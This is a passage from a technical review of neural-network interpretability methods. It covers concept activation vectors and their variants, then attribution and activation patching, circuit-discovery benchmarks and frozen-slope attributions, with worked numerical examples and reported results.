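TCAV works on any model with internal activations and a differentiable output. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) used it on a network that predicts income from census data, with concepts such as "female" taken directly from a column of the data. They also applied it to language models and to two models that combine images and text, CLIP and LLaVA. CLIP has no class logit to differentiate, so they used the similarity between a zebra picture and the words "a photo of a zebra".

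*Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies TCAV to a model that predicts how students interact with teaching videos. The paper scores each concept by the share of examples for which the model is more sensitive to that concept than to a random one. It corrects its significance tests for 150 combinations of layer and concept, whereas Kim and colleagues corrected for two tests.

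*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) examines models that grade people speaking a second language. It tests whether attributes such as gender or first language affect the grade or are only detectable in the activations. The models output a number instead of a class, so the method differentiates the predicted grade. It also scales each concept direction by the average length of the activations so that effect sizes can be compared across layers and models.

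## Which direction stands for a concept, and how much does the choice matter?

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and a logit can rise along one and fall along the other. The difference between average activations with and without the concept often matches this movement better than a classifier's weights do. Some concepts have no single direction, so researchers have also tried curved concept functions, regions and longer steps. Even along the right direction, the size of a derivative depends on the step length chosen as one unit of change.

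### Detecting a concept and changing it

Suppose a layer has two activations. A concept c affects only the first, but both contain an unrelated signal n, such as the brightness of the image:

a1 = c + n

a2 = n

logit = a1 + 2a2

The best detector subtracts a2 from a1, which gives c whatever the value of n. Its direction is (1, −1), and the logit's derivative along it is 1 − 2 = −1. But raising c by 1 moves the activations by (1, 0), which raises the logit by 1. The derivative along the detector's direction therefore has the wrong sign, even though the detector is perfect and the network is linear. A step of (1, −1) raises c by 2 but also lowers n by 1, and the fall in n lowers the logit by more than the rise in c raises it.

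The standard CAV of Kim and colleagues is a detector, since it consists of a classifier's weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such directions filters and propose patterns instead, a distinction they take from brain imaging research. A filter predicts the concept from the activations, while a pattern predicts the activations from the concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is simply

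v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

If n has the same average in both groups, it cancels, and the pattern points along (1, 0).

If n differs between the groups, the pattern can be wrong too. Suppose c is 1 in the concept examples and 0 in the others, and n averages 0.5 lower in the concept examples. The pattern is then (0.5, −0.5), the same direction as the detector, and the derivative along it is −0.5. Patterns therefore don't solve the problem of correlated concepts, such as the colour and orientation of the bars in the previous section.

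### How closely patterns match real changes

Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, and took the difference between their activations as the true direction. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and increased the brightness of X-rays of children's hands. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular yellow beak, and chose the other parts at random.

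Patterns were closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier, in every convolutional layer of the classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets. The SVM, however, was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend filters, such as the SVM's weights, for deciding whether a concept is present.

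They then computed TCAV scores for the birds. Because each class depends on one part, the score for that part should be far from the neutral 0.5. With patterns, it was as far from 0.5 as possible for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while filters did less well. However, a direction that gave the wrong sign for every image would also pass this test, because a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1.

All methods got a perfect result on ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this network's sensitivity spreads over the whole image, which makes noise less important. Another possible explanation is that only averaging and a linear layer follow ResNet18's last block, so any direction must score 0 or 1 for activations taken there.

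A retraining experiment provides stronger evidence. Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in the training data, which the networks learned to use as a shortcut. To remove the shortcut, they trained the networks further with the penalty

(∇f · v)²

which discourages any response along the concept direction v. When every test image had a timestamp, the accuracy of VGG16 was 28% before this correction, 36% after a correction with the SVM direction, and 69% with the pattern. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%. The advantage was much smaller in a vision transformer, where the pattern raised accuracy from 67% to 73% and a logistic regression filter raised it to 72%.

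### Differentiating a curved concept

Some concepts do not correspond to any single direction. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, train a second network g to estimate the concept, usually by adapting a copy of the original model. Its gradient gives a separate direction at each activation. For one concept, they define

concept gradient = (∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²

To first order, the shortest step that raises g by 1 is ∇g / ‖∇g‖². The formula gives the effect of this step on the output f. If g is linear, this effect has the same sign as the derivative of f along an ordinary CAV.

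For example, suppose the output is a single activation a and the concept is a². The concept gradient is 1/(2a), which is 0.25 at a = 2 and −0.25 at a = −2. Strengthening the concept means moving a away from zero, which raises the output when a is positive and lowers it when a is negative, so no fixed direction can represent both cases.

The method still has the detector's problem. In the example with c and n, a perfect concept function is g = a1 − a2, and the concept gradient is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. The shortest step that raises g by 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers n by 0.5. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many changes to the activations raise the concept by the same amount. They consider the shortest one the natural choice, but a real change to an image need not change the activations that way.

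With several concepts, the result also depends on whether the others stay fixed. In an example from the paper, the output is x0 + x1 and the concepts are x0 and x0 + 0.1x1. Their concept gradients are 1 and about 1.09 when calculated separately, but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly, which holds the other concept fixed. The first is −9 because raising x0 by 1 without changing the second concept requires lowering x1 by 10, so the output falls by 9. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different changes to the input. Bai and colleagues found that separate calculations agreed better with human labels.

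A test on real datasets measured the share of relevant concepts that each method ranked among its top 30. Concept gradients scored 6% higher than CAVs when each method used its best layer, and 30% higher when scores were averaged over layers. Human labels defined which concepts were relevant, so the test can't show whether the model relied on those concepts.

### Regions instead of directions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example of a concept without a direction. A classifier may put tigers, lions, cows and zebras into four clusters that flat boundaries can separate from one another. But if the tigers and zebras lie at opposite corners, no flat boundary separates the striped animals from the others. The "exactly one is positive" concept in the first section has the same arrangement.

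They use a nonlinear classifier to divide the activations into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent. They replace the TCAV score with the TCAR score, the share of a class's examples that lie inside the concept region. Unlike the TCAV score, the TCAR score is not based on a derivative, so it doesn't measure how the output would respond to a change.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the true share of examples in which people had marked the concept:

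| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. But TCAV doesn't measure how common a concept is in a class, so its link between yellow wings and American crows, which have black wings, isn't necessarily an error. The comparison also used the penultimate layer, where TCAV can usually give only 0 or 1 for a two-class model such as the heartbeat model, so it couldn't match the share of examples containing a concept when that share was in between.

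### Taking a longer step

Pfau and colleagues call the finite-step method from the previous section robust concept activation vectors (RCAV). It still uses a single direction, so it accounts for curvature in the layers after the step but not for differences in how images express the concept. To measure these differences, they changed the concept in each image, recorded how the activations moved, and tested how well a single direction could reproduce all the movements. By their measure, the fit was 24% to 44% for textures on clothes and 37% to 84% for contrast in tissue images. They use the lower fit to explain why RCAV did worse on the clothes.

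Their results for individual layers don't follow this pattern. In the tissue images, RCAV ordered 89% of image pairs correctly in the layer with a fit of 37%, but only 83% in a layer with a fit of 80%. The layer also affects the comparison with TCAV. The 45% in the previous section came from the earliest layer they tested. In three later layers, TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of pairs correctly.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, apply integrated gradients to concepts. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) compares an activation a with a baseline a′:

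ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × [average of ∇h · v on the straight path from a′ to a]

The first factor is the distance moved along the concept direction, and the second is the average directional derivative along the path. If the baseline is the same activation moved back along v, so that a′ = a − λv, the formula reduces to h(a) − h(a′). ICS is then a finite difference like RCAV, except that it removes some of the concept, while RCAV adds more.

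With a fixed baseline, such as a black image, the sign of ICS is easy to misread. Reversing v changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same, and "striped" gets the same score as its opposite. A positive score means that the movement along this axis raised the output, which can happen because the image has fewer stripes than the baseline. In the last layer of a two-class model, with a baseline where the probability is 0.5, Schrouff and colleagues derive

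ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between v and the layer's weights, and p is the class probability. Every concept's score therefore has the same sign, which depends only on the prediction.

One test of ICS used a network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical, a task for which their colour was irrelevant. TCAV scores for colour were nevertheless significant in two of the three layers, and re-estimating the CAV could flip the score for an irrelevant concept between 0 and 1. ICS was close to zero for colour and about 0.5 or −0.5 for orientation. The ordinary derivatives were also smaller for colour than for orientation, so some of the improvement may come from keeping their size, which TCAV discards, rather than from the integration.

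In a study with 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners, participants guessed whether a model would label each of 40 images "zebra". They were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with scores for the whole class, and 82% when they also saw ICS scores for the image. The ICS scores may have revealed the answer, because ICS depends on the model's output. In the example Schrouff and colleagues show, the model did not predict "zebra" and all the scores were zero.

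### How much do the scores vary?

Every CAV also depends on the images used to estimate it, including those without the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed with a simple attack that the rather arbitrary choice of these comparison images can strongly affect the result. When the CAV is a difference of means, changing the comparison images changes their average, and therefore the direction.

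Wenkmann and Garreau proved that when a CAV is computed with N randomly chosen comparison images, its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, and they confirmed this on images, text and tables. The variance of a single derivative falls at the same rate. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because some derivatives are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV reverses their sign.

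Suppose the rest of the network is linear and the true derivative is zero. The estimate is equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative, so the TCAV score is 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, however many images one uses. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing count with a smooth curve:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(αS)

S is the derivative for one image, and Φ rises gradually from 0 to 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. If the estimates of S have a standard deviation of 0.1 and α is 1, the score typically lies between 0.46 and 0.54. With a hundred times as many images, the range narrows to between 0.496 and 0.504.

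The two papers disagree on how to use a limited number of images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among several CAVs and averaging the TCAV scores, since the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to estimate one CAV from all the images and apply the smooth curve. They show that, under a Gaussian model and with a suitable α, this gives the same average score as the multi-run method with no more variance. Splitting the images makes sense for the original score because a better CAV doesn't reliably improve it, but that reason doesn't apply to the smooth score.

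The classifier also matters. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) compared SVMs with differences of means, which they call SignalCAVs. In one layer of a DenseNet trained to recognise blond hair, the SVM scores for neckties had a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.40, while the difference of means gave a score of 1 every time. The difference of means was also steadier in most of their other tests, though a steady score can still be wrong if the direction is consistently wrong.

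### Testing only at the last layer

In most classifiers, the last step from activations to logits is affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by weights and adds a constant. The gradient of the logit for class k is then the same weight vector, w_k, for every input, so the TCAV score for one CAV, v, is always 0 or 1. E-TCAV finds this score from the sign of the dot product w_k · v, without running any images of the class through the network. In experiments by Aslam and colleagues, this reduced computing time by 13% to 32%.

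They propose using the result as a substitute for the scores of the layers just before it. To test this, they measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the scores of two layers. They compared the penultimate layer with five earlier layers in three image classifiers on four datasets, using differences of means. Agreement was above 0.75 in 45 of these 60 comparisons and perfect for all five layers of a language model that detects toxic comments. But it was only 0.20 for one DenseNet layer on photographs of faces and 0.24 for an earlier layer of ResNet50 on ImageNet.

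Some of the agreement follows from the architecture. In ResNet50 and Inception v3, the only step between the last block and the penultimate layer is averaging over positions. Averaging is linear, so a difference of means estimated from the same images must give the same derivative at both layers. The agreement of at least 0.95 between them on every dataset is therefore not evidence that they represent concepts similarly. The DenseNet result of 0.20 came from a layer followed by nonlinear steps.

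The threshold of 0.75 is also lenient. When scores are either 0 or 1, an agreement of 0.75 means that a quarter of the concepts have opposite scores in the two layers, and random scores would agree half the time. On ImageNet, SVMs mostly gave higher agreement, so Aslam and colleagues recommend using them there instead. But higher agreement between layers doesn't establish that the directions are right.

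The advantage of testing only at the last layer is that the derivative exactly predicts how a step of any length changes the logit. But the score can't show whether the network responds to a concept differently in different images. That variation now lies entirely in how each image's activations move when the concept changes, which a single CAV ignores. The last layer may also have lost information about a texture or colour that earlier layers used to recognise the object, so a low score there does not rule out that the concept influenced the prediction earlier on.

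### How long is one unit of a concept?

Activations have no natural units. In the example with c and n, we can multiply a2 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10 without changing what the network computes. The logit becomes a1 + 0.2a2, and the perfect detector becomes a1 − 0.1a2. The derivative along the detector changes from −1 to 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The pattern is still (1, 0), and the derivative along it is still 1. More generally, Pahde and colleagues show that a pattern scales in proportion to a rescaled activation, which exactly offsets the change in the gradient.

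This holds only if the pattern keeps its original length. Researchers usually scale concept directions to length one, which doesn't change the sign of a derivative but can change which of two derivatives is larger. Bai and colleagues give an example with two hidden activations, h0 and h1, where the concepts are c0 = 100h0 and c1 = h1. The output is 10h0 + h1, which equals 0.1c0 + c1.

The table shows the effect of three kinds of step. For the last row, suppose that images with and without each concept typically differ by 20 in c0 and by 1 in c1.

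| Step | Effect for c0 | Effect for c1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length one in the activations | 10 | 1 |
| One unit of the concept | 0.1 | 1 |
| Typical difference between images | 2 | 1 |

c0 looks ten times as important as c1 in the first row, but less important than c1 in the second. The concept gradient gives the second row, and a pattern at its original length gives the third. A unit of a concept is meaningful when the concept is a measured quantity, such as the size of a cell. It is harder to define for "striped", where the typical difference between images is a more natural choice. Bai and colleagues found that the scaling made little difference in practice, probably because trained networks rarely have such unequal activations.

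## How do derivatives show which internal components produced an output?

Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations. The estimates are usually good for attention heads but can be badly wrong for larger parts of a model. Other methods hold the nonlinear parts of a network at their current values. This divides an output exactly among the components, but the slopes do not predict the effect of a small change.

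### Replacing one activation at a time

The directions in the previous two sections stood for human concepts. To find which components produced an output, researchers instead run a model on two similar prompts and use the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts as the direction.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains activation patching with a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The first prompt, known as the clean one, is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The procedure for one component is:

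1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but replace the component's activation with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers compute the output, and measure how much the metric has changed.

The two prompts share their grammar and both names, so the parts of the model that process these behave the same way in both runs. A change in the metric therefore shows where the model stores the information about who gave the bag. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the residual stream in the early layers had an effect only at the giver's name. From layers 7 and 8 onwards, it had an effect at the last token instead, so the model moves the information to the last token in layers 7 and 8.

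The replacement can also go the other way, from the corrupted prompt into the clean run. This tests whether the model needs a component to produce the right answer, rather than whether that component can restore it. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, and we replace the activations of one head at a time. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run identifies both heads, because each can restore the answer alone, but putting corrupted activations into the clean run identifies neither, because the other head still produces the answer. If the model needs both heads, only putting corrupted activations into the clean run identifies them.

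The drawback is that every pair of prompts requires one run per component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron separately at each position.

### Estimating every replacement from one gradient

Let m(a) be the metric in the corrupted run when a component's activation is a. Activation patching measures m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted). The first-order Taylor approximation gives

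m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted) ≈ ∇m(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

The right-hand side is the attribution patching score, which is the directional derivative along the unnormalized difference between the two activations. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations of all the components, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives all the gradients.

Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head individually at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

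A small example shows how the estimates can differ from the real effects. Suppose three components have the activations a, b and c, and the metric is

m = 4 ReLU(a + b − 1) + c

| Component | Corrupted | Clean | Gradient | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate for b is twice the actual effect, because the ReLU switches off halfway through the change. The example also shows a limitation of activation patching itself. The three actual effects add up to 3, but replacing all three activations together raises the metric by only 1, from 2 to 3. When a has its clean value, the ReLU stays on as b falls, so the change in b has its full effect of −4.

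### How close are the estimates?

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching worked well for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries, keys and values, and for most layer outputs. It worked badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. The layers rescale the residual stream, so the effect of a change depends on its relative size, and replacing the whole stream is a large change. The first MLP in this model seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, which represent separate words, so there is little reason to expect a smooth response between two of them.

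*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and actual effects on 100 pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation between them was 0.98 for attention outputs but 0.20 for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.01.

Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both methods to π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions, and found no significant correlation between their results (0.089). For changes to direction words in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the measured effect was negative.

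Nanda recommends using attribution patching to search for important components, then activation patching to test those with the highest scores. The second step exposes overestimates, so they do little harm. Underestimates are worse because components with low scores never reach that step.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention as one cause of such misses. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one position already has almost all the weight, small changes in the scores barely change the weights.

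For example, with two positions, the first one's weight is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). At a difference of 6, the weight is 0.998 and its derivative is about 0.0025. If a patched key changes the difference to −2, the predicted fall in the weight from the derivative is 0.02, but the actual fall is 0.88.

The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and to use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, the correction removed most of the serious misses among attention components on a prompt about which country a city is in.

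Components can also receive low scores because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

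Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute scores. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives a score of 1, which raises the average enough for the component to stand out. This method corrected the largest misses among MLP neurons, but it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel for one prompt often do not cancel for another.

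The AtP\* method combines both corrections. In models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, it found the most important components in fewer runs than any other method tested, and ordinary attribution patching came second. To check for important components that AtP\* still missed, a further test replaces random groups of low-scoring components together and calculates an upper limit on the effect that any one of them could have.

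### Adding the second-order term

A more general correction uses curvature. If δ is the difference between the two activations and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to the component's activation, the leading part of the error is

½ δ · Hδ

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute this term with one additional backward pass per component. They also tried a correction that needs less computation because it uses only the curvature of a neuron's own nonlinear function. Its errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction, because that curvature was almost unrelated to the curvature of the whole response (correlation 0.04). Most of the error comes from the layers after the component.

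Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching's average error for the five components with the largest effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The table shows some of these results. The last column is for a method that divides the change into five steps and recomputes both derivatives at each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order term added | Five second-order steps |
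|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In the third row, a single second-order step overshot because the change was so large. The last three rows are puzzling. The derivatives along the path from one activation to the other must add up to the true effect, so the error should approach zero as the steps get shorter, but for Pythia-410M on the IOI task it levelled off at about 18%. Either the output changes too sharply along the path for this many steps to capture, or the estimates and the real patches do not correspond to exactly the same change.

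The second-order term also helps identify unreliable first-order estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with an error above 50%. Most of the flagged estimates had smaller errors, so the score is mainly useful for deciding where a real patch is worth running. In GPT-2, for example, it flagged a head that helps to detect repeated names. The head ranked 7th by actual effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Including the second-order term moved it up to 12th.

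### From components to circuits

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. The connections, or edges, also have activations that one can patch. Each component reads the sum of the outputs of earlier components from the residual stream, so it is possible to replace the output of component u only where component v reads it. The linear estimate of the effect is

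(change in u's output) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

Edge attribution patching computes the gradients for all edges in one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked the edges by the absolute value of their attribution scores and kept the highest. They tested the method on three tasks for which other researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. On average, it recovered these circuits better than ACDC, an automated method that tests edges by actually patching them.

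The ranking was evidently useful even though many of the estimated scores were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the actual effects (R² = 0.27). For one edge with a large error, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric changed less and less along the way, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change.

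The metric also matters. Some researchers use the KL divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the patch. Before patching, this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. The logit difference avoids this problem.

Integrated gradients can reduce the error, as they do for input pixels. Hanna and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that moves the token embeddings from one prompt's values to the other's in a few steps and scores each component using its average gradient along the way. The internal activations usually follow curved paths when the embeddings move in a straight line, so the scores within a layer may not add up to the total change in the output. Another version moves the activations of one layer at a time in a straight line, but the amount of computation then grows with the number of layers.

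### The circuit benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on four tasks and four language models. To test a circuit, they give everything outside it the activations from a second prompt with a different answer. They then measure its faithfulness:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)]

A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. They do this for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and calculate the average distance from 1. Lower is better. The results for the IOI task were:

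| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

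Averaging gradients over inputs did best overall, but averaging them over activations did better on a harder set of school science questions. There, Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.37 with gradients averaged over activations, 0.22 with gradients averaged over inputs and 0.18 with ordinary edge attribution patching. Selecting whole components works badly partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

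The weak result for real activation patching in Qwen-2.5 is surprising, since attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real activation patching because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, whereas a small circuit leaves out most edges at once. As in the example with a, b and c, separate effects do not determine the joint effect. The benchmark therefore measures whether a ranking produces good circuits, not how accurately it estimates individual patches.

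Later entries improved the rankings in other ways. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking directly. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, mostly keeps the components that currently rank highest, and adjusts the scores so that the circuit does better on the task. After a single ordinary training step, the expected scores are those of integrated gradients, up to a constant shift. Further training takes into account how components work together. The final ranking differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly in how it ranked MLPs, for which attribution patching had correlated poorly with real patches.

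This method leads the benchmark's public ranking with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The ranking uses average faithfulness instead of the distance from 1, so a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, which can happen when they leave out components that work against it. The method therefore finds components that promote an answer, but its circuits do not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour.

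Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. They add a measure of how often a circuit ranks the right answer first, with more weight given to small circuits. Their standard method sometimes scored slightly below integrated gradients on this measure.

### Holding nonlinear parts constant

All these methods use derivatives of the actual network, and the errors arise because the slopes change along the way. A different approach treats the slopes as constants. Many language models use the function x · sigmoid(x), known as Swish or SiLU. At x = 1, the sigmoid is 0.731. If we freeze it at this value, we get the linear function 0.731x, which reproduces the output of 0.731 at x = 1. The true derivative also includes the change in the sigmoid:

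sigmoid(1) + 1 × sigmoid(1) × (1 − sigmoid(1)) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928

The table shows how well the two slopes predict the effect of moving x from 1 to other values:

| New value of x | Actual change | Predicted from the derivative | Predicted from the frozen slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| 3 | 2.127 | 1.855 | 1.462 |
| 0 | −0.731 | −0.928 | −0.731 |
| −1 | −1.000 | −1.855 | −1.462 |

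The derivative is necessarily more accurate for the small step. The frozen slope is exact for a move to zero because it equals the output divided by the input, which is the average slope between 0 and 1. DeepLIFT would use the same value as its multiplier with a reference of zero. For other large steps, either slope can be more accurate.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies this idea to whole language models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The method freezes three things at their values for a given prompt: the nonlinear factor in each MLP, the attention weights, and the number by which each normalisation step divides. In the models tested, the remaining operations are all multiplications by fixed matrices and additions of the results. The output vector for the next token is then a sum with one term per input token,

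y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

where x_i is a token's embedding and J_i is a matrix. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian. It reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit precision and one in a thousand in 16-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output.

This accuracy confirms that the calculation is correct, but not that the model is nearly linear. Any function of the form g(x) · x equals a constant times x at a single point, however strongly g varies. Golden notes that the match holds only for the prompt at which the matrices were computed, not for nearby inputs. The ordinary Jacobian is the right tool for predicting how the output responds to small changes in the input. The detached Jacobian is a form of attribution because it divides up an output.

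Like other attributions, it depends on choices. For a product of two inputs, x1x2, at the point (2, 3), one can freeze either factor, or use the half rule, which halves both derivatives:

| Treatment | Slopes for x1 and x2 | Slopes times inputs | Predicted effect of raising x1 by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True derivative | 3 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 0.3 |
| x1 frozen | 0 and 2 | 0 and 6 | 0 |
| x2 frozen | 3 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 0.3 |
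| Half rule | 1.5 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0.15 |

The output is 6. The last three treatments each give a total of 6 but divide it differently, while the true derivative gives a total of 12. MLPs in recent language models contain such products. Golden freezes one factor, so all the credit passes through the other.

The matrices can still be informative about a single prediction. Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most" after "The bridge out of Marin is the". Golden found that a few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect, and that the strongest output directions corresponded to candidate words such as "most" and "one".

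### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trace effects between features inside a model by holding parts of the model fixed. A feature is a learned unit that is active for few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. The method replaces the MLPs with a network trained to imitate them using such features, and adds the imitation error as a constant. It also fixes the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values for the prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the graph shows the largest contributions as edges.

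For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 2. It reaches a later feature through an attention weight of 0.5 and a fixed weight of 6, and normalisation divides by 4. Its contribution is

2 × 0.5 × 6 / 4 = 1.5

If the other features contribute 12/4 = 3, the later feature's input is 4.5. With everything frozen, removing the first feature lowers this input by exactly 1.5. In the real model, the removal might also reduce the normalisation factor from 4 to 3.5. The other contributions would then rise to 12/3.5 = 3.43, and the input would fall by only 1.07. The attention pattern might also change. A graph with fixed attention cannot show why a head attended to a particular token.

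Researchers therefore test the graphs by changing features in the original model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated one case study with ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model was given a city and had to name the capital of its state. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. These results were similar to those of the original study, which used learned features, and are good evidence that the model works out the state before naming its capital. Testing the strength of individual edges would require comparing the predicted and actual changes in the later neurons.

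### Relevance patching

Frozen slopes can also replace the gradient in attribution patching. Jafari and colleagues call this relevance patching. They take the slopes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a model's output back through the layers while keeping the total constant. The score of a component is

(difference between the two activations) · (slope with nonlinear parts frozen)

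The method still requires two forward passes and one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues freeze the normalisation factors and the nonlinear factor of each activation function, and apply the half rule to products in MLPs. There is also a rule for freezing attention weights, but they did not use it in these experiments.

The table shows the correlation with activation patching on the IOI task for five of the eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

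| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
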